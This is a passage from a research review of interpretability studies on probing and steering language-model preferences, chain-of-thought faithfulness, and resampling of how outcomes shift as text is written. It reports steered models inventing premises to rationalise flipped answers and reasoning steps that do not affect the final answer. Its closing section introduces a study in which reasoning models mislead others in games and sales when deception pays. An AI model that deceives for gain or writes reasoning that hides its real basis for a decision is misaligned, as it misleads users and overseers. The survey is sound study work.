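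In Gemma, at layer 23 of 62, the chance that the model chose the favoured task rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector controlled choices about as well when one task was harmful and the other was benign. Under six persona prompts, it raised the chance from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

Editing only one of the tasks had a weaker effect. When both tasks were benign, subtracting enough of the vector from one made the model reliably reject it, but adding the vector made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already valued most benign tasks highly, which left little room for an increase.

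The researchers chose the layer in a preliminary sweep of 50 pairs, a few of which recurred in the main test. They settled the range of c after seeing the main results, so they describe it as exploratory. Choosing settings this way could inflate a small effect, but it is unlikely to explain a swing across almost the whole scale. The choice of settings does affect how easily others could find the effect. The earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported only a weak, though statistically significant, effect of steering on the same model.

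Steering could make the evil persona choose a helpful task against its instructions, which is evidence against the explanation that the vector made the model more obedient to its persona prompt rather than changing how it ranked the tasks. Another possible explanation is that the vector only makes a passage more prominent. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not rule out every explanation of this kind.

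The result did not replicate in Qwen-3.5-122B. At the layer tested, the probe was slightly more accurate than the one at Gemma's steering layer (0.946 against 0.874), but the steering swing was only 0.06, compared with Gemma's 0.94. Increasing the strength to as much as c = 2 raised the swing to at most 0.17. This pilot covered only ten pairs and six layers. Qwen-3.5-122B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering along a single direction tends to work less well in such models. The choice of direction also matters. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found that adding a direction for a model's confidence in its own course to an option's prompt tokens did not make Qwen3-8B choose that option more often.

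### Transplanting the end of the prompt

Steering changed the activations at the tasks. Gilg and colleagues used activation patching in Gemma to test whether the choice was present at the end of the prompt. They ran each pair in both orders, copied the activations at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's stated choice reversed. They call this evidence tentative.

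Patching all layers at once reversed 57% of 9,611 choices. Patching single layers had almost no effect up to layer 24 and reversed more than half the choices from layer 28 to layer 34. From layer 35, it again had almost no effect, even though the probe could still read the preference well beyond that point. Steering on the task tokens worked best between layers 17 and 26. These ranges suggest that the network evaluates each task at that task's own tokens, then gathers a result at the end-of-turn token, and has finished reading that result by layer 35.

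The transplant could carry the choice as a position ("the second task") or as a particular task ("the maths problem"). To find out which, Gilg and colleagues varied the prompt that received it. In a subset of prompts where the standard transplant reversed 84% of choices, replacing both tasks with unrelated ones cut the rate to 31%. Renaming the options from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered it only to 75%. They conclude that the token carries both a positional signal, which accounts for the 31%, and a signal for the preferred task, which accounts for the other 53 points.

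The second conclusion is less secure than the first. Suppose the model prefers the maths problem in either order, and maths comes first in the receiving prompt but second in the donor prompt. The receiving run will switch to the story if the transplanted state carries "second", but will stay with maths if it carries "maths". So a task signal could reverse the choice only where the model picked different tasks in the two orders. The drop from 84% to 31% might instead mean that a positional signal works better when the rest of the prompt matches the one it came from.

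A state that encodes "second" is a nearly finished answer to one question, whereas a state that encodes how much the model favours maths could influence many answers. The steering results suggest that the task tokens encode this kind of preference, but the transplant is weaker evidence that the end of the prompt does.

### Realised and unrealised losses

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found the opposite pattern, in which they could read a state relevant to risk-taking but not use it to control behaviour. They tested whether language models show the realisation effect seen in people, who tend to take more risks after an unrealised loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and fewer after a realised loss.

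The first analysis covered only behaviour, in a pooled set of 25 models. Each prompt described a gain or loss, and the model had to give a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The answers varied with the description but did not match the human pattern. For example, realised losses increased the models' wagers, whereas they reduce people's wagers.

Walsh and Barkett then examined one model, Gemma 3 4B. They took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was realised or unrealised, and subtracted the average layer-18 activations for one group from those for the other to get a direction. The realised version scored higher on this direction 91% of the time in new pairs of the same kind, and 81% of the time in the prompts that asked for a wager or an investment choice.

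The researchers added the direction at the last token in the sequence while the model generated its answer, at four positive strengths and one negative strength. The average wager rose slightly at every strength, including the negative one, by 7 to 15 francs. If the direction controlled risk-taking, the negative strength should have had the opposite effect from the positive ones. The median change in both wager and risk preference was zero at every strength.

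A push that is too weak would do nothing in either direction, so the lack of a reversal under a negative push does not support Walsh and Barkett's claim that the steering was not simply too weak. Their other evidence is more persuasive. Within matched pairs, the difference in the realisation score had almost no correlation with the difference in wager (r = 0.07) or in risk preference (r = 0.00). The model's activations distinguished the two kinds of outcome, but even without steering there was little sign that the strength of the distinction affected the answer.

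They also tried to steer the model's answer when it had to label each outcome as realised or unrealised. Steering along the direction raised the share of "realised" labels from 14% to 20%, and steering against it lowered the share to 12%. The direction therefore affected these labels somewhat, although accuracy stayed near chance and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. The null result for wagers comes from one layer and one token position in one small model.

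### Wrong answers that steering did not correct

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of hallucination, or false statements, before a model began its answer. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. They trained probes at the end of the prompt and at four positions in the answer to distinguish questions the model got right from those it got wrong.

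The measure of performance was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be an error than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. At the end of the prompt, the AUC was 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B, 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 for Pythia-160M, so the signal was fairly weak even in the larger models. A simple measure of the probabilities the model gave its own answer tokens did better than the probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 0.75, against 0.67 for the best probe. The probes' advantage is that they can be used before the model writes an answer.

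In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probes did better at the end of the prompt than four tokens into the answer, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038. Neither difference is significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, although Roy and colleagues state that the first is. With seven tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

To test whether the hallucination direction controls the answer, researchers added it to the activations at the end of the prompt, at three positive and three negative strengths. None of the originally wrong answers became right in any model at any strength.

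This is a demanding test of a causal role. If a model has never learned who won a particular tennis final, reducing a signal for "probably wrong" cannot supply the name. The same signal might still affect whether the model hedges or declines to answer, which the correction rate does not measure. An exact zero is also surprising, because Roy and colleagues report it even when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, where chance alone would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones. The procedure or the scoring may therefore be faulty. The experiment is better evidence that this kind of steering does not correct factual errors than that the readable state has no effect.

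### Why reading and control come apart

The simplest explanation is that the network does not use the information for the behaviour in question. A prompt's activations contain much that is irrelevant to any one answer, such as which language a request for a sum is written in. The realisation result fits this explanation, since the score did not track wagers in ordinary runs. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts a related rule in its design: if a probe is accurate but steering along its direction rarely changes the output, the probe has probably picked up a regularity in the dataset.

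The network may also use the information through a different direction from the one the probe found. Many directions may separate the examples, and a probe can find any of them, but steering requires one that later layers respond to. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in Gemma 2-2B, using questions about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". At the last token of the prompt, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers to most questions about invented places.

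The researchers built one direction for detecting invented entities and another for producing a refusal. The two were about 83 degrees apart (cosine 0.12), so moving the activations 15 units along the detection direction moves them only 1.8 units along the refusal direction. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal increases this to about 5.6 units. On a separate set of questions, steering with the rotated direction during generation raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler fabrications. Only one of 55 questions about real entities produced a false alarm.

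Galeone and colleagues counted refusals, which is an easier test than requiring correct answers, as Roy and colleagues did. For a choice between two output formats, a single direction both detected and controlled the model's behaviour, but this direction was nearly perpendicular to another built from activations in the two conditions. Galeone and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the angle between directions predicts how well steering will work.

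The intervention may also be in the wrong place. In Gemma-3-27B, the preference probe generalised best at layer 32, but steering was most effective at layer 23, so steering only at layer 32 would have underestimated the effect. Roy and colleagues steered at the best probe layer and also tried the final layer, always at a single token. Walsh and Barkett tried only layer 18. None of these tests changed the earlier tokens that contained the relevant facts, which later tokens could still access through attention. Finding the right place may not be enough. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports that, in an artificial causal-reasoning task, steering at a site with a verified causal role had a steady effect that was too small to produce the desired behaviour.

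Finally, the network may encode the same information in several directions, so changing one may not change the behaviour. Gilg and colleagues found signs of this when they removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations at every token. The model's choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the vector at layer 23, where steering worked best. Several other directions could also predict utilities for familiar topics, although only the original one generalised well to new topics.

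### Whether the vector normally drives the choice

Steering showed that adding the preference vector is sufficient to change Gemma's choice, but the removal result suggests that the vector is not necessary for the choice the model would otherwise make. The steering result therefore does not show what normally determines Gemma's choice.

The two findings could both hold if the vector is one of several routes by which a task's value affects the choice. Gilg and colleagues also consider whether removing any single direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. That fits poorly with their controls, in which removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the preference vector, with agreement falling as low as 75%. They suggest that the random removals disrupted other directions that the choice depends on. Removing a larger set of preference-related directions together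 would be a better test of whether the model needs them.

The transplant experiment, which stays closer to normal operation, suggests that the state at the end-of-turn token normally contributes to the choice. But more than 40% of choices did not reverse even when that token's activations were replaced at every layer, so in many cases the rest of the prompt was enough to keep the original answer.

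### A choice in the first few words

All three studies of control asked for very short answers or for a choice that appears at the start of the reply. Gilg and colleagues had the model pick one of two tasks, Walsh and Barkett asked for two numbers, and Roy and colleagues asked trivia questions.

When a reply opens with the name of an option, the prompt almost inevitably determines the choice. The network's output at the last position of the prompt is a set of probabilities for the first token. If that token is "A" or "B", the network has already computed the probability of each choice, and only sampling remains. This would be true even of a model that could not plan two tokens ahead, so Dong and colleagues discarded such replies.

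Gilg and colleagues identify a direction that predicts choices across topics. Intervening on it at the tokens of the tasks controls those choices before the network produces any output. But the experiment doesn't show that a choice made after a page of argument would already be determined at the end of the prompt. A phrase sampled early in the argument could still change the conclusion, and in a forced choice the network writes no argument first.

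Another of their experiments changed what the model wrote further into its reply. They gave Gemma-3-27B nine long business scenarios, each containing an ethical problem, such as a finance chief who wants help with an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Each scenario had a matching harmless version, with a routine detail in place of the problem. Adding the preference vector to the problematic passage, only while the model processed the prompt, suppressed the warning the model would otherwise have given. Subtracting the vector from the corresponding passage in the harmless versions made the model raise an invented ethical concern in 49% of replies, compared with none without steering. Subtracting it from a neutral passage elsewhere instead did so in only 2%.

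A change to the prompt's representation can therefore affect content that may not appear until later in a reply. This effect does not show when the content was determined, because the network attends to the altered cache entries at every decoding step. A warning may have been determined before the model began to write, or it may have arisen partway through an email, as the model drew on a passage that the intervention had made look suspicious.

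## Decisions present before written reasoning begins

In Gilg and colleagues' forced-choice tasks, the model gave its answer in the first few words. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer or action, can put hundreds of tokens between the prompt and the behaviour. The model could use those tokens to work out its choice, so finding the choice in its activations before it writes any of them is stronger evidence of an early decision.

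### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement followed from premises about the order of objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

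Each prompt gave four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the model's activations at that last colon. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no", which gave a direction. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely their activations pointed in this direction. They randomised which answer was option A so that the direction could not work just by predicting a letter.

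The table gives the range across the five models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 correct replies per model and task and replaced the reasoning with either dots or a version GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
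|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

Detecting only the correct answer might explain some of the probe's figures, as with Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but not all of them. Gemma 2 9B got 88% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUC of about 0.9 at most. The actual AUC was 0.999, so the probe must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes. It could still have picked up some feature of the wording that misleads the model, and Cox and colleagues did not compare it with a separate text encoder.

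They attribute the weaker results on logical deduction to models working out the answer as they write. This fits the comparison between tasks, but the pattern reverses between models on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and also had the highest AUC. The smaller models may have given less consistent answers, which no probe could predict well.

Choices of action can be just as predictable. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models trained to reason at length before responding. Each prompt contained a request and a list of software tools, such as a weather lookup, and the model had to decide whether to call one. Probes applied just before the first reasoning token predicted that decision on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of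 model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to almost 1 by the end. The early probe's prediction matched the final probe's more than 80% of the time.

It is often obvious from the prompt whether any listed tool suits the request, so a baseline using only the text would help here too. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, included such a baseline and found no early decision. Its probes had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, which was not statistically better than the text baseline's 0.631. The AUC rose to 0.976 only at the end, and *Why2Speak* warns that a probe at that point may be reading information copied from the model's own explanation.

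### Steering towards the other answer

Both Cox's and Esakkiraja's teams then steered the models with directions taken from before the reasoning. Cox's team added the direction at every token after the prompt, including those that stated the answer. Esakkiraja's team added it during both prompt processing and decoding. Neither experiment therefore isolates the effect of the model's state before it starts writing.

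In an abstract titled *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report that steering flipped the answer in over 50% of cases, though in the full paper they write only that it "often" did. A 50% rate would be unimpressive by itself, because a model reduced to guessing on balanced yes/no questions would also change half of its answers. Cox and colleagues therefore also steered with random directions of the same length, perpendicular to the probe direction. As the strength increased, the flip rate for random directions generally levelled off at around half. The probe direction was more effective in every case, most clearly in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which random steering affected least.

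Esakkiraja and colleagues report flip rates of 7% to 79%. The table shows the results at the strongest setting, each based on 100 examples. The figures in brackets are for Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched off, which was not possible with GLM.

| Model and benchmark | Steered away from calling a tool | Steered towards calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% (18%) | 62% (29%) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% (20%) | 53% (27%) |
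| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true/false task flipped no decisions. In all four comparisons, steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decisions less often when reasoning was switched off. This should not happen if the reasoning only puts a finished decision into words. Reasoning gives the steering more tokens to act on, and each slanted sentence becomes input for the next, so at least part of the effect seems to build up in the text.

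### The reasoning after a flip

Some steered models invented a premise to fit the new answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. Others stated the facts correctly but drew the opposite conclusion, which Cox and colleagues call non-entailment. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues use "hallucination" for reasoning with both faults.

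Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against a general breakdown, because a model has to reason competently to find a false premise that supports its answer. But in a random sample of 200 flipped replies, GPT-5-mini labelled 54% as hallucination, 24% as confabulation and 20% as non-entailment. Hallucination also became more common as steering got stronger. In many of these flips, then, the steering may have damaged the reasoning as well as changing the answer. Non-entailment suggests that the answer did not come from the written premises, but Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may have acted directly on the answer tokens.

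Qwen3-4B's reasoning also adapted to the steering. A user asked it to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it still wrote that it couldn't play music, but then set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models sort such changes into six categories. Among the When2Call cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool, the two models agreed on a category for 58, and 53 of these involved invented facts, default values or user intentions. Steering away from a tool call more often produced hesitation. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B wrote nearly three times as much as it had without steering, questioned whether the tool also needed a state, and ended by asking for more details.

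The researchers conclude that the chain of thought often rationalises the flipped decision. However, the steering was also active while the model wrote the reasoning, so it could have slanted the text directly. We would expect the reasoning to argue for the steered action whether the decision shaped the text or the text shaped the decision. The judges also knew which reply was steered and in which direction.

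### Measuring the effect of one step

Besides steering, researchers can test whether reasoning matters by editing its text and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this for individual reasoning steps in eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They make small changes to the numbers in a step, cut the reasoning off there, add "The final result is", and measure the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives after its full reasoning.

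Altering one step may have no effect because other steps already support the answer. The researchers therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If D_intact and D_altered are the resulting changes in probability, the step's True-Thinking Score is

TTS = ½ (|D_intact| + |D_altered|)

Suppose a step checks an earlier calculation. If the calculation is intact, changing the check lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.90 to 0.88. If the calculation has been altered, changing the check lowers it from 0.50 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. Testing only with the calculation intact would have made the check look almost useless.

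Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. On problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, only 6.4% of steps in a distilled Qwen 2.5 model scored above 0.3.

A step can score low because the model is already likely to give the answer or because it is still unlikely to, so a low score doesn't show that the model knew the answer before it began. For example, a model multiplying 347 by 26 might write "347 × 20 = 6,940". If it had to answer immediately after that line, it might give 9,022 a probability of 2%, and altering the line might leave that at 2%. The line would then score zero even though the rest of the working depends on it. This may be one reason why later steps had higher scores on average.

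Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, so many steps were unnecessary once the rest of the reasoning was written. But finished reasoning often contains the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters mainly copied the stated answer from a completed chain, which made the intermediate steps seem unnecessary. When the researchers instead stopped the models during generation on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step.

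Researchers can also change whether a model uses a step. Zhao and colleagues found a direction that distinguishes high-scoring from low-scoring steps, and added it to steps containing an error that the distilled Qwen model had ignored. On competition problems, this turned right answers into wrong ones in 55% of cases at the most effective layer, compared with 4% for a random direction. In a Llama 3.1 model, the figure was 18%.

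### Rationalisation or a revisable leaning

These results could mean that the model has made its decision by the end of the prompt and the reasoning rationalises it. They could also mean that the early state is a leaning, which the reasoning usually confirms but can overturn. A high AUC is compatible with both. If reasoning confirmed the leaning on nine out of ten questions and reversed it on the other, a probe that detected the leaning perfectly would still predict 90% of the answers.

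Replacing the model's reasoning distinguishes the two readings better. Dots in place of the reasoning rarely changed the answers to anachronism questions, so the models seldom needed it. But misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model, and a model that was only justifying a fixed decision should have ignored the misleading text. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that it can still be overturned. GPT-5 supplied the errors, so the test does not show how often a model's own reasoning changes its answer.

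The result with dots is also weaker evidence of an early decision than it seems. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers when dots replaced the reasoning, yet the probe's AUC on that task was only 0.69. The model may have worked out the answer while processing the dots and the closing phrase "So the best answer is:", rather than by the earlier colon.

The two readings also differ on what should happen when the early probe points to an answer that the model does not finally give, so these mismatches are another test. Esakkiraja and colleagues' agreement rate leaves room for them in up to a fifth of cases, but an overall rate cannot show whether the model's leaning changed or the probe was wrong. Following individual questions can help separate these explanations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to track the coming answer throughout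 the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B.

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. This switch is hard to explain as rationalisation of the initial choice.

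Other cases look settled from the start. For 215 of 522 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the probe began with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never fell below that level. On a question about the term "New World Order", the model went through the four options three times with no change in the probe's confidence. Signs of reconsideration, sudden realisation or backtracking appeared in 2.0% of steps in these cases, compared with 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that such passages usually reflect real uncertainty. However, they found that neither the probe nor the text consistently changed first.

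In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction that Esakkiraja and colleagues tested, the decisions that flipped had longer reasoning before steering than those that did not. When they steered Qwen3-4B towards tool calls on When2Call, the average was 420 tokens for decisions that flipped and 158 for those that did not. We would expect this if models' leanings vary in strength and models write more when they are less settled.

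The probe's confidence did not reliably indicate that strength. It gave a tool call a 99.9% probability in the salon case, where steering flipped the decision, and 100% in a weather request, where steering made the reasoning more than three times as long but did not flip the decision. Steering may also fail to flip a decision because it misses the relevant mechanism. Cox and colleagues could predict the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, to anachronism questions with an AUC above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect. They speculate that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

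The results suggest that a model leans toward an answer before it writes its reasoning, more strongly on some questions than on others. When the leaning is strongest, it is hard to distinguish from a decision, and much of the reasoning that follows may have no effect on the answer. But the misleading-reasoning test and the Python case show that even a confident early signal can be reversed.

### Why easy questions are a poor guide to hard ones

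At the end of the prompt, each token has passed through the network's layers only once. That may be enough to recall a fact or notice an anachronism. A problem with many dependent steps may need more successive operations than the layers can perform, in which case the model has to write down intermediate results and process them again. Before it writes those results, the model may not have computed an answer that a probe could detect.

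Boppana and colleagues found this contrast within the same models. On MMLU, their probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the model wrote. To measure how far the text lagged behind, the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose for the probe and for another language model that only read the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Difficulty also depends on the model. Among DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled versions, the larger models' MMLU answers were generally easier to predict early.

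Experiments that insert errors provide similar evidence. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a correct solution, cut off the rest and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high. Human annotators who checked a random sample put it at 24%, which was still above their figures for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters carried through far fewer errors on the two harder sets.

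Following an inserted error doesn't prove that the model needed to reason. Among the MMLU subjects, Gemma followed errors most often (53.7%) on "global facts", which mostly tests recall. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident false statement about it. Such acceptance still fits a weak leaning that text can overturn, but it is different from working out an answer step by step.

In an online summary of their study, Zhao, Sun and colleagues argue that harder problems do not necessarily produce more faithful reasoning, because even solutions to AIME problems contain many decorative steps. This need not conflict with the other findings, since a long solution can include many steps with no measurable effect and still reach an answer that was unavailable at the start.

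None of these experiments tested a preference that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Choosing between the sure £50 and the gamble takes little calculation, so an early leaning might predict the choice well, as it did for the questions about social acceptability. If the same model had to analyse a company's accounts before recommending an investment, researchers might detect its risk preference at the end of the prompt, but the recommendation could still depend on figures the model had not yet calculated.

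## Resampling studies: how the likely outcome changes as text is written

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. When a language model plays the first role, it says it has thought of something, answers the questions and names an object at the end. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the model never commits to one object during the game. At any point several objects fit the answers so far, and each new answer rules some of them out. If the user regenerates the final reply, the model may therefore name a different object that fits the same answers.

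Suppose a model is playing Twenty Questions and, if asked to reveal its object at the start, would name an elephant in 40% of replies, a piano in 30%, a dog in 20% and a car in 10%. The user asks whether the object is alive. If the model's answers follow the same odds, it will say "no" 40% of the time, and after that answer the chance of a piano is 30/40, or 75%. The piano is now the likely outcome because sampling happened to produce "no". *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this argument into a classroom exercise and compares it to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game, in which nobody picks an object beforehand and one emerges from the questions and answers.

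In the test protocol from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a model hosts a game of hangman and has to choose a secret word. The researchers then split the game into copies at one point and ask in each copy whether the secret word is a different candidate. A host with one word in mind should say "yes" to at most one candidate.

If regenerated replies name different objects, the outcome was not near-certain at the point where they branched. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model that names an elephant every time may have fixed on it at the start, or an elephant may be its usual example of an object. Shanahan and colleagues extend the argument from objects to characters, saying that a chatbot has a set of possible roles that fit the conversation so far. Their claim is about the range of possible outputs, which researchers can measure by resampling, and they do not mean that the network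 explicitly represents this set.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues introduced a way to make this measurement at every token of a reply. They had GPT-3.5 write one reply, the base path. At each position they took up to ten possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations after each one. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answers. If o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after token w at position t, the outcome distribution at that position is

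o_t = Σ_w p(w | prompt, earlier tokens) × o_{t,w}

Suppose a reply about the sure £50 and the gamble could continue with "Although" (70%) or "Because" (30%). The model takes the gamble in 20% of continuations after "Although" and in 90% of those after "Because". Before the word appears, the chance of the gamble is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41%. If the model samples "Because", the chance rises to 90%. Bigelow and colleagues call a token like this a forking token, because replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome.

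The chance of an outcome before a word is written is always the average of its chances after the word, so it can change a lot only where the outcome was still open. This limits how often a strongly favoured outcome can come into doubt. If the prompt gives the gamble a 5% chance, at most 0.05/0.5 = 10% of sampled replies can reach a point where the gamble is at least as likely as not. The limit applies only to replies sampled with the settings that define the outcome distribution. A greedy reply can drift further because it always takes the most probable token.

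In one of Bigelow and colleagues' examples, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth and her films. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model named Mia Sara as the actress born on that date. After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the start of the reply and nearly 100% at the end, so measuring it only at the last token would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

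Other forks came at tokens with no obvious bearing on the answer. In a school maths problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". The correct answer was the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through.

A statistical test found at least one sudden change in the likely outcome in 63% of replies for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for MMLU, between 27% and 32% for two sets of maths problems and a set of multi-step factual questions, 7% for short stories and none for tracking a coin through a series of flips. Each figure comes from about 30 prompts. Where the test found no change, the model usually favoured one answer throughout, so on many of these prompts the outcome was close to certain before the reply began.

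The changes on the base path leave out the forks that sampling did not take, so Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a reply reaches its end without picking a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution. This chance can be low even when the risk at each token is small. With a 2% risk at each of 80 tokens, for example, it is 0.98^80, or about 20%. The average chance for each task ranged from 13% to 33%. It was 20% even in the coin task, where no reply had a sudden change on its base path.

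Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they will say, whereas language models may decide as they write. A person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story would correct the slip, but a model might continue with a story about a hole. Forking tokens are good evidence that the outcome was open, but weaker evidence that the model had no plan. The network could represent two possible answers in advance, with sampling determining which one it writes, much as the small path-finding models carried information about a correct route they did not write.

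### Long stable stretches

With 30 continuations per token, some apparent shifts are noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations on 100 MMLU questions, and with 1,000 on two of them. For an outcome with a probability of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 continuations, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters at every sentence.

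As the number of continuations rose, most of the fluctuation disappeared. The outcome distribution was then flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with sudden shifts between them, sometimes at a single token. To check that the fluctuation that disappeared was noise, the researchers compared estimates from separate batches of continuations. The differences shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, as independent sampling predicts.

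This pattern makes it possible to estimate the likely outcome from fewer continuations. A program looks for the sudden shifts, then averages the estimates from neighbouring positions within each stretch between them. With five continuations at every fourth token, averaging improved the estimates about as much as collecting five times as many continuations. It did not help at the largest shifts, where neighbouring positions provide little useful information. Sampling at wider intervals could miss a shift.

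In the two small models studied, most tokens had almost no effect on the final answer, and a few had a large effect. This counts against the idea that every word moves the outcome a little. The study covers only short multiple-choice answers, so longer and more open-ended replies may behave differently.

### When reasoning turns towards deception

A multiple-choice answer is not much like a preference. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, resampled a behaviour that is closer to a disposition: misleading someone when there is something to gain. They used three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 20B, all of which reason before acting. No prompt asked for deception, but each of five environments rewarded it:

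- In Bluff, a player puts cards face down and announces their rank. The move counts as deceptive if any card does not match.
- In Maze Guide, a guide earns money for every instruction given to an explorer who cannot see the whole maze. Any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive.
- In Investment Advisor, an adviser paid by commission can recommend the product with the highest commission, which has the lowest expected return and the highest volatility.
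- In Car Sales, a seller can hide or play down a known defect.
- In Offer Negotiation, a job candidate can falsely claim to have a better offer elsewhere.

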